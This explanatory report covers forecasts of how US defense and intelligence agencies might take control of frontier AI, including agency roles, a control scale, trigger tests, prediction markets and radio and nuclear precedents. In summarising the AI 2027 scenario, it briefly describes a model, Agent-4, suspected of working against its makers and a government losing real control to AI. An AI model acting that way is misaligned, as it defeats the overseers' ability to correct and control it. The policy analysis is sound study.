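# Triggers That Forecasts Name for National-Security Control of Frontier AI

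## Civilian oversight, national-security control and what counts as a trigger

Since 2024, several forecasts have predicted that US defense and intelligence agencies will take over decisions about the most advanced AI. Private companies now make most of those decisions, and some civilian officials monitor them. Each forecast names events that would trigger the change, such as an AI that can break into well-defended computer networks, the theft of a leading system by a foreign state, or AI that does the research needed to build better AI. "Control" in these predictions can mean a few officials testing a product before its launch or a guarded state laboratory. Some disagreements about whether the forecasts are coming true arise because people mean different kinds of control.

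### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. It can lose that status within months as more capable models appear. In the United States, a handful of private companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the system performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why theft is so prominent in the forecasts. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and no agency can recall them once they are downloaded. Distillation copies part of a model without using its weights, by training a new model on the existing one's outputs.

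Two terms describe how dangerous a model is. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what their other tools allow, so a recipe available in any library provides little uplift. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government promises or requires stronger measures. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reviewed the companies' own thresholds and found that some were incomplete. Anthropic had not yet specified what would put a model into its next safety level, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response.

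### Civilian bodies and security bodies

Civilian oversight means oversight by bodies outside defense and intelligence. For frontier AI, the main one is the Commerce Department, which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. NIST houses a small testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and much of the writing about it uses that name. The new name is consistent with a September 2026 order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Some agencies have yet to follow that order, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

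Under the mandate on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with cyber, biological and chemical risks named first. A civilian body therefore already works on security questions, but it has no power to order a company to do anything.

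On the security side, the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025. The NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's work as intercepting foreign communications, cybersecurity and direct support to troops. The NSA states that its authorities limit it to gathering intelligence on foreign powers, organizations and persons and on international terrorists. Any NSA evaluation of an American company's product therefore relies on the agency's cybersecurity role.

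The Director of National Intelligence oversees the NSA and 17 other intelligence bodies, sets priorities, allocates their main budget and advises the president. The law also requires the director to protect intelligence sources and methods from disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2025). That duty is a reason not to publish much about how an agency tests anything.

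National-security control means that defense or intelligence agencies decide, wholly or in part, how a frontier model is built, secured, released or used. The clearest current case is the "covered frontier model", a category that Trump created on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the civilian cyber-defense agency, part of Homeland Security) to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models qualify as covered frontier models. The order gives NIST a consulting role in designing the system but does not list it among those the director must consult on that decision.

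The civilian and security bodies differ most visibly in how secretive they are. The order says the government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model scored. A developer can refuse to hand a model over but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Refusal probably does keep a model somewhat obscure until launch, since the agency may find it hard to assess an unreleased model without its maker's help. The NSA has also been reticent about the program. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

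*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) compares this with government drug approval and vehicle safety checks. In those areas, the public can usually read the criteria, comment on proposed rules, and eventually see records that courts and journalists can examine. Hickok finds no requirement in the June order for unclassified reports to Congress, no role for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and no route for freedom-of-information requests.

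The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. CAISSI is not a drug regulator. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but they "neither provided for public transparency" nor covered every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hickok also cites news that the administration had asked the center to stop publishing its assessments. Yet NIST's site has an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, released on 16 June, after that news broke. Either the request lapsed or it never covered foreign models.

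Security agencies are subject to civilian oversight, but much of it happens in secret. The Senate confirms their most senior leaders, mostly through its intelligence committee for posts outside the Pentagon, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community (IC)* (2026) explains. The intelligence agencies also have their own inspector general. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, which accompanied the intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, has a classified annex, while the public learns the total funding that the agencies requested. A few legislators and their cleared staff can ask the agencies hard questions, but rival companies, professors and newspapers mostly cannot.

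The Commerce center also has far less money than the intelligence agencies. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, and a bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The national intelligence budget request for the same year was $81.9 billion. Most of that has nothing to do with testing AI, but a president who wants a difficult model examined quickly will notice that the intelligence agencies have the staff and the computers.

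### Levels of control

The table sets out a scale from 0 to 5 for how much the government decides. The examples at levels 3, 4 and 5 are hypothetical.

| Level | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the company decides alone | A company launches a model without telling any agency beforehand |
| 1 | Tests the model or gets early access | NIST's agreements to see new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release |
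| 2 | Decides on release, or on who gets access | The administration makes Anthropic suspend access to a model in June 2026 |
| 3 | Sets security rules and clearances inside the company | Engineers need a government clearance to handle the weights |
| 4 | Directs the work or has priority use | An agency compels a company to serve a defense contract ahead of its other customers |
| 5 | Runs a merged or state-owned project | One government laboratory absorbs the leading companies' researchers and computers |

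Level 1 can be voluntary or compulsory. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it did not require them to run any particular test. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

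A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centers. This is a mild forerunner of level 3. Help with security becomes level 3 once a company cannot refuse it.

The most likely legal tool for level 4 is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the act also covers the distribution of scarce materials and services. Read literally, it would let a president direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would amount to a takeover even if the government bought no shares, but whether courts or Congress would allow it is disputed.

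Level 5 also has official advocates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Other forecasters expect soft nationalization, in which government control grows through contracts, security rules and release conditions without state ownership. On this scale, that is a move from level 1 towards level 4, without reaching level 5.

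### Whose control

The scale doesn't show who holds the power, which can be civilian or security agencies at any level. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the moon landings as a state project, which is level 5. Every shift therefore needs separate measures of how much control there is and who holds it, since one can change without the other. Biden's order required companies to report to the Commerce Department, while Trump's gives the NSA the deciding voice on covered models. The compulsion ended and the level stayed at about 1, but control moved towards the security agencies.

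The reason for a measure does not determine who controls it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a national-security tool, to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Formally, that is level 2 under civilian control. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, with Commerce's own testing center only peripherally involved. The office that issues an order may not be the one that decided on it, so it is worth recording both where the evidence allows.

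Moves involving the White House are even harder to classify. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Such a move gives the president more direct control but does not give power to a defense or intelligence agency. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that in the same month Trump made Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", leading a coordinating group that includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (a consumer regulator), the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. Coordination alone does not count as national-security control, but if the group starts to decide which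 models are released, it will count in part.

### What counts as a trigger

A trigger is an event or finding that a forecast says will cause a shift towards national-security control. The definition requires a causal claim because governments also extend their power for other reasons.

National-security control can develop through a slow trend. Models get a little better each month, the Pentagon buys a little more, contracts add a few more conditions, and after three years an agency has some control that nobody can trace to a particular day. A pretext is an event that gives officials the occasion to take power they already wanted. A justification given afterwards cites an event that did not produce the control. If an agency acquires a veto over releases in March and later defends it by citing a theft of model weights that it discovered in May, the theft may be a good argument for the veto,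 but it did not cause the agency to acquire it.

Three tests help to tell a real trigger from these: whether the event came before the decision, whether the decision-makers cited it, and whether the new power addresses the danger it revealed.

The creation of the office of Director of National Intelligence passes all three tests. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came first. The commission that investigated them recommended a single head for the intelligence agencies, and Congress acted on that advice in 2004. The response fitted because the commission wanted agencies to share information better, and the new director's job was to make them do so. The 2003 invasion of Iraq also came after the attacks, and officials constantly cited them, but the same commission found no evidence that Iraq had helped to carry them out. The invasion therefore fails the test of fit, which is the test most likely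 to expose a pretext.

These tests are harder to apply to AI. The date that matters is the day officials learned of a danger, because a theft that goes unnoticed for a year cannot trigger anything during that year. Secrecy also weakens the citation test. Executive Order 14409 refers to "new national security considerations" but names no incident or model, so outsiders must infer its motive from timing and from what officials told reporters. Fit is easier to check because it depends on what a measure does. The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it fits a scare about hacking but would be an odd response to one about pathogens. Even if an event passes all three tests, some doubt remains, because the trend might have produced the same measure a year later without any event.

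### Takeoff speed and lead time

Several of the forecasts depend on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers and so speed up the development of better AI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, which takes months in a fast takeoff and many years in a slow one.

Lead time is the time between the first reliable sign of a trigger and the trigger itself. If test scores climb steadily for a year before a model can hack into a bank, officials have a year to prepare. But a model's weights may be stolen without warning.

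## How the main forecasts say control will shift

The forecasts disagree mostly about how suddenly the government will take control. Some predict that Washington will neglect advanced AI for years and then take it over within months. Others expect agencies to gain control piece by piece. Several documents that people cite as forecasts are proposals. The two are easy to confuse because writers who expect a takeover usually also recommend how to carry it out.

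### A sudden awakening by 2027 or 2028

The best-known prediction appears in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2030.

His predicted chain of events begins with ordinary commercial progress. By about 2025 or 2026, AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start to widely automate software engineering and other office jobs. Each advance would persuade more scientists, executives and officials that AGI was close. The first terrifying demonstrations would come during these years, perhaps from a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks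 critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

Aschenbrenner also expects someone to discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies, and thinks this "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". He argues that no private company can withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. Adequate defense would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and physical protection for data centers, much of which only the state can provide. Espionage matters more to his argument than the demonstrations do, because a frightening demonstration could equally lead to a licensing law or a research grant, while proof that the companies can't keep their models from a rival state is a reason for the government to take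 over their security.

At the end of the chain Aschenbrenner forecasts, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, and doesn't think the military will necessarily employ the researchers. This is still level 5 on the scale from 0 to 5, because the companies' separate projects become one.

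Two comparisons support the prediction that Washington will act late and then all at once. One is the response to Covid, which many officials were still dismissing in late February 2020. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The other is the response to the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but his warnings got little response until experiments had convinced most of his colleagues. The government then started the Manhattan Project.

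Both comparisons show that a slow government can suddenly become very active. But Aschenbrenner chose two cases in which the government eventually acted, and a fair test would also include dangers that officials saw coming and did little about. Covid is also a poor guide to who ends up in charge, because the response, though enormous, consisted largely of spending and closures under civilian officials.

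Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he spends much of the chapter arguing that government control is necessary. An argument that the government should take over is only weak evidence that it will.

### Control in stages, with a different cause for each

In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the US government increases its control of frontier AI several times. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models are named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it could influence the decisions it is meant to predict.

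In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon quietly contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, but its own procurement rules slow the work. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI testers. The model is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who include technology executives, warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to the contract.

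Then China steals Agent-2's weights. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. In May, the contract requires everyone working on the models to get a security clearance within two months, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers. This is level 3. Aschenbrenner rates such a theft highly as a trigger, but here it leads only to tighter security, and OpenBrain still runs its own research.

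The larger changes have other causes. By August 2027, AI systems dominate AI research, and officials begin to wonder whether a six-month lead could leave a rival defenseless. The government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and prepares a contingency plan to take other companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Public anger, fear of the model and worry about OpenBrain's power lead the government to expand the contract again and create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back off when employees protest.

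The government consolidates the American companies' computing power in only one of AI 2027's two endings. In that ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain gives up its lead over China's DeepCent while it builds a safer model. To restore the lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The immediate trigger for the consolidation is therefore fear of losing to China, and the leaked memo contributes only by leading to the slowdown.

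The merger also depends on consent. The other companies' leaders accept token payments, bring no lawsuits and get places in the new organization, so the scenario does not show whether the act would work against a company that fought back. The security agencies do not gain sole control either, because the enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. In the other ending, the committee keeps racing and hands Agent-4's successor more and more authority, so the government loses real control while keeping its formal powers.

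The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. It recommends neither. The dates are less certain than the monthly format suggests. The scenario has AI reach superhuman coding in March 2027, but the writers' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2030 when they published it, and they thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster.

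The group's advice differs sharply from its prediction. According to Axios, in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, whereas a single merged project would concentrate power.

### Many levers and no single project

Cheng and Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, published "Soft Nationalization" in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay. They predict that officials will respond to each new security worry with whatever combination of powers seems sufficient and practical, then add more if the worry grows. They reject the idea of one large project and expect full nationalization only as a last resort. They list thirteen groups of powers, including mild ones such as monitoring a company's daily operations, as well as limits on customers, control over computing power, clearances for staff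 and government shareholdings.

Cheng and Katzke do not single out one trigger, and their three examples have very different causes. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers with huge salaries in early 2027, and the U.S. government responds with a low level of control. In the second, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and Washington draws the AI companies further into defense work. In the third, a biotechnology startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses in 2035, and the government takes over that one company and restricts the whole line of research. Cheng and Katzke present all three as illustrations and do not estimate their probabilities.

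The main argument against a single project is that seizing the AI teams of Microsoft, Google and Meta would provoke lawsuits, destroy shareholder value and perhaps lose the United States its lead. Each company was worth more than $1 trillion and had built its AI teams into the rest of its business. AI has also attracted more than $1 trillion of private funding.

A sufficiently frightened government might accept all of those drawbacks, and governments tend to defer less to courts and shareholders in an emergency. Cheng and Katzke's better argument is that ownership adds little once the government has control. If an agency can already decide who uses a model, who works on it and how the company guards it, buying the company would mostly add legal problems. This argument is persuasive when the concern is hacking tools or secrecy, but less so when officials want to win a race, because regulating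 five separate companies doesn't combine their computers. Combining them is the purpose of the merger in *AI 2027*.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast and Aschenbrenner's are closer than their labels suggest, since both involve contracts and neither requires the government to own the companies. They differ on whether the companies stay separate and on how quickly government involvement grows. Cheng and Katzke think growth over two to five years is at least as likely as a sudden increase within a couple of months.

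The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, gives a more recent version of the gradual forecast, in three stages. The government first gains visibility through reporting and testing. It then requires its permission for some deployments. Finally, it integrates the companies into its operations, with classified development, secure facilities and priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or a crisis intervenes.

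The article names four triggers for reaching the third stage or going beyond it:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber, biology, automated research or strategic planning
- a major training run or jump in ability that regulators learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The second of these is unusual because what frightens the government is its own ignorance. Officials could conclude that they should have known about a model even if it did no harm and wasn't especially dangerous. The Cairo Review expects the companies to end up much like defense contractors, privately owned but with clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. It treats the disputes of early and mid-2026 as signs that this has begun. Because the forecast was written after those disputes, its fit with them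 is weaker evidence than the same fit would be for a forecast written in 2024.

### Proposals that people cite as forecasts

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year investigating how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. Most of the report is advice on securing data centers, supply chains and staff, but it also predicts that if the United States launches such a project, it will recognize the need "abruptly". The Harrises expect that warning shots may get the security agencies' attention, and that with luck these will be shocking demonstrations rather than attacks or accidents.

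Harris and Harris argued that a government that waits for a trigger will start its secure project with insecure parts, because replacing Chinese-made components in the supply chain takes years, and even some of the research behind better security takes months or years. At one data center they examined, which had cost about $2 billion, a former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris wanted secure construction to start at once, whether or not Washington ever chose a national project. They left open whether such a project should own the companies, hire them or subsidize them.

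In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project. This was the first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) and included a role for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk reported. The recommendation doesn't depend on a future event, because the commission's reason for acting is competition with China, which already exists. In a report on an interview with two commissioners, Axios (2025) noted that neither the administration nor Congress then intended to regulate the AI industry much. The recommendation is evidence of what one official body wanted, but much weaker evidence of what Congress would do. The Obsolete Newsletter also criticized the commission for resting its call on "threadbare evidence".

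In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) name a financial trigger for nationalization rather than a security one. Under their proposal, the state could own an AI company without any defense or intelligence agency directing it.

### Tabletop exercises and betting odds

In a tabletop exercise, people act as presidents, executives and generals in a simulated crisis. The AI Futures Project ran several while researching *AI 2027*, which credits them with forcing more concrete thinking than ordinary discussion does. Exercises are good at exposing gaps in a scenario, such as who would sign an order or what the trailing companies would want in return. They can't show how likely an outcome is, because the organizers choose the opening situation and the players know the game is about AI.

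Forecasting markets give probabilities, and the most relevant markets are on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The figures below are from January and September 2025, before the government's interventions of 2026.

| Question | Deadline | Probability | Copy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*: "soft nationalization" of any frontier company | Start of 2030 | 78% | September 2025 |
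| The same market: "hard nationalization" of any frontier company | Start of 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
| *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* | Before 2030 | 23% | September 2025 |
| Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, related question: a top US lab nationalized | By 2030 | 42% | January 2025 |
| The same page: OpenAI nationalized or subject to the Defense Production Act | Mid-2030 | 31% | January 2025 |
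| The same page: the US or UK nationalizes any frontier lab | By 2035 | 44% | January 2025 |

These numbers warrant a lot of caution because the markets held little money, even play money, and some of the prices seem inconsistent. Adding a second country and another five years should substantially raise the chance of a nationalization, yet the price rises only from 42% to 44%. The bettors probably weren't comparing the questions.

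The wording of the questions matters even more for interpreting the prices. The Anthropic question counts only dominant "direct managerial authority" over the company or its major technologies. Security rules or a veto over one release would probably not qualify, so the 23% estimate covers roughly levels 4 and 5. Manifold's separate question about when the first lab will be nationalized excludes relationships that merely resemble those between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner compared his project to that kind of relationship, so his prediction could largely come true without the market counting it as nationalization. The prices most plausibly suggest that bettors thought growing government control was more likely than not by 2030 and an outright takeover was considerably less likely.

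### Whether officials who see a danger will act on it

The predictions all assume that officials will act once they understand the danger, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Officials learn about frontier models largely from the companies and from advisers with a stake in the outcome. The drawbacks of intervening are immediate and certain, while the evidence of danger is usually open to dispute. In *AI 2027*, for example, officials see what Agent-2 can do to computer networks, but industry advisers talk the president out of a government takeover.

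Harris and Harris reported in 2024 that, according to company insiders, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. By 2025 they judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If infiltration alone were enough to trigger the government project, it should already have started. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit told them that legislators who knew how compromised one lab might be would have a "significant appetite to shut this all down", by which he meant moving the most sensitive work out of the companies. He may be right, but he was guessing how legislators would react to something they hadn't been told, and two published warnings had not produced that reaction.

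Aschenbrenner answers the objection that officials are slow by saying that his forecast already includes delay. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" but thinks fear will overcome the obstacles once the threat is close enough. For him the open question is when the government steps in. A forecast that allowed for unlimited delay could never be proved wrong, but his includes dates. If the leading companies are still running separate projects at the end of 2028, he will have been wrong about the timing and perhaps about the mechanism.

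The blocking of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 supports a weaker version of the assumption. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards, and the government acted before anyone had settled who had the authority to make such decisions. Officials moved fast against what they took to be a danger, but they stopped at level 2 and left the company in charge of its research. So far that looks more like Cheng and Katzke's levers than Aschenbrenner's project, although a scare over one model's safeguards is weak evidence of how a president would respond to a far more serious one.

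### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Prediction or advice | Trigger | Level of control reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Prediction, mixed with advocacy | Consensus that AGI is near, frightening demonstrations, discovery of Chinese infiltration | 5 | 2027–28 |
| *AI 2027*, before the endings divide | Prediction | Theft of Agent-2, then automated AI research and a leaked memo | 3, rising to 4 | February to October 2027 |
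| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Prediction, if the committee votes to slow down | Fear of losing the lead to China | 5 | November 2027 |
| Cheng and Katzke | Prediction | Any growing security concern | 1 to 4, with 5 as a last resort | None given |
| The Cairo Review | Prediction | Capability threshold, loss of visibility, military dependence or geopolitical shock | Up to 4, with 5 only after a crisis | Late 2020s |
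| Harris and Harris | Advice, with a conditional prediction | Warning shots and an abrupt recognition of the need | Left open, up to 5 | None for the project; secure building to start in 2025 |
| USCC | Advice | Existing rivalry with China | 5 | Whenever Congress agrees |
| Schneier and Sanders | Advice | Investors reject the companies | 5, not necessarily under security agencies | Whenever that happens |

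## What put earlier technologies under military or civilian control

Several technologies have alarmed Washington, including the atomic bomb, Aschenbrenner's main precedent, but the armed forces took charge of only some of them. The six cases here are radio, nuclear fission, spaceflight, cryptography, recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens. In each case, the alarm and the government's response can be dated, and the officials who ended up with the power can be identified.

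### Radio

Before 1912, anyone in the United States could put up a transmitter and use any wavelength. The Navy wanted rules, partly because other stations interfered with its own, but commercial firms resisted and Congress mostly sided with them. In January 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog, and its operator's distress call brought help for about 1,650 people. Seventeen months later Congress passed the first radio law, which required large passenger ships to carry a radio and one operator. The law put more transmitters on the air but didn't settle who could use them when, so the interference got worse.

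The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, and more than 1,500 people died. A ship about 20 miles away missed the distress call because its only operator had stopped listening after 16 hours on duty. Two days after the sinking, the New York Herald published *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912). In August the U.S. Congress (1912) made it an offense to transmit across state lines without a license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, a civilian. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *August 1912* describes this as the first law to regulate radio operators on land.

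Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank, but a Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the sinking, according to Howeth (1963) in *Achievement of Federal Regulation*, a chapter of a naval history of radio. The pressure for the bill had come from abroad. The Senate had left a 1906 radio treaty unratified for more than five years, and the other signatories withdrew America's invitation to the next conference. The Senate then ratified the treaty, which obliged Congress to pass a law to carry it out. The 1910 elections had also weakened the radio companies' allies in Congress. Howeth thinks the sinking guaranteed the law's passage but did not cause it. By the tests for a real trigger, the sinking came too late to explain the law's contents, though it helps explain the vote.

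The civilian licensing law required every license to let the president close a station, or hand it to any government department, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with compensation to the owner. This clause, which became more important later, meant that the president already had the power to put stations under military control.

The Navy's control of radio began before America entered the war. When fighting broke out in Europe in August 1914, President Wilson ordered the Navy to censor international radio messages to protect American neutrality. American Marconi, the British-owned company that dominated the business, disputed the order. According to White's *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*, the Navy shut the company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, for three and a half months over a message from a British cruiser. Marconi went to court and lost, and the station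 reopened in January 1915 on the Navy's terms.

In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, backed a bill to push companies out of ship-to-shore radio and urged Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. He cited interference, duplicated effort and poor discipline on the air, and thought the government had to control the stations before any hint of hostilities. The industry had attacked a draft of the bill in November, at a meeting the Commerce Department arranged. Marconi's general manager said the company had offered its whole organization to the government for use in war, so the president needed no extra powers in peacetime. Others warned that a government that both competed with companies and set their rules would kill invention. On 30 March 1917, a week before the United States entered the war, Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels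 to President Woodrow Wilson*, was still asking for the government to buy the stations and operate them "in peace and war". He put it more bluntly in the companion text, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, writing, "Authority to operate or close stations on outbreak of war is not sufficient."

Congress had not passed his bill when it declared war on 6 April, but the Navy could take over stations without it. The White House's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), issued the same day, used the 1912 clause to take over any stations the Navy required, allowed the closure of the rest and left enforcement to Daniels. The Navy took 59 stations. It became illegal for ordinary citizens even to own a working receiver.

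Daniels then tried to make the arrangement permanent. A later chapter of the naval history, Howeth's *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (1963), describes how officials used "wartime necessity as a reason" to buy one company's stations and then Marconi's coastal stations. This is close to a pretext, because the Navy had wanted these stations before the war. When Daniels revived his bill in December 1918, a congressman accused him of taking over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress". The Republicans had just won both chambers, and on 16 January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the bill. Wilson approved the return of the stations, effective 1 March 1920, nearly sixteen months after the armistice.

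The return was only partial. The government still owned most of the coastal stations, and Congress let the Navy carry commercial messages where private service was lacking, at first for two years and from 1927 permanently. After the committee's vote, most naval officials gave up on a state monopoly and backed a strong American-controlled company instead. With the Navy's encouragement, General Electric bought American Marconi in 1919 and built the Radio Corporation of America from it. This achieved one of the Navy's main aims, ending British ownership of American Marconi.

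### Nuclear fission

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. By the following spring many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible, and they were the first to try to control the knowledge. Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold their results in February 1939, but the French team refused and the attempt failed that year. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that when the scientists raised secrecy with the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they liked, since the government would do nothing. By June the scientists had arranged for a committee to read papers on fission before journals could print them.

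This private secrecy probably hindered German reactor work. A paper that American scientists withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Civilian scientists also introduced the rule that nobody should learn more than their task required, which many people later blamed on the Army. Quist thinks they did it largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets.

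The official response was slow. Einstein signed his warning about a German bomb in August 1939, and it reached Roosevelt on 11 October, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. A small committee met ten days later. In its report, the committee named an atomic bomb as a possibility and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The request was sensible given that the committee did not know whether the physics would work, but it fell far short of a national effort.

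The work expanded two years later, after Britain's MAUD committee concluded in the summer of 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. He did not wait for an American panel to finish checking them, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt told him to speed up the work and created a policy group that included the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff. Quist regards that choice of members as effectively assigning the project to the Army, although the Army did not take over until 17 June 1942.

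The order to expedite work on the atomic bomb came in October 1941, two months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) reminded the president in March that he had been expediting the work on the president's instructions since their October meeting. James Conant, Bush's deputy, told the program's scientists about the all-out effort on 6 December, the day before the attack. The American panel had estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt received that report in late November but did not answer it until 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war. The war in Europe and the fear of a German bomb therefore explain the decision, and America's entry into the war probably explains why funding and Army involvement followed so easily.

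The Army took control of the atomic bomb project 32 months after Einstein's letter was delivered. Aschenbrenner is right that Washington was slow and then moved very fast. A technical report from an ally prompted the change, not a frightening demonstration. The first bomb exploded almost four years after that report.

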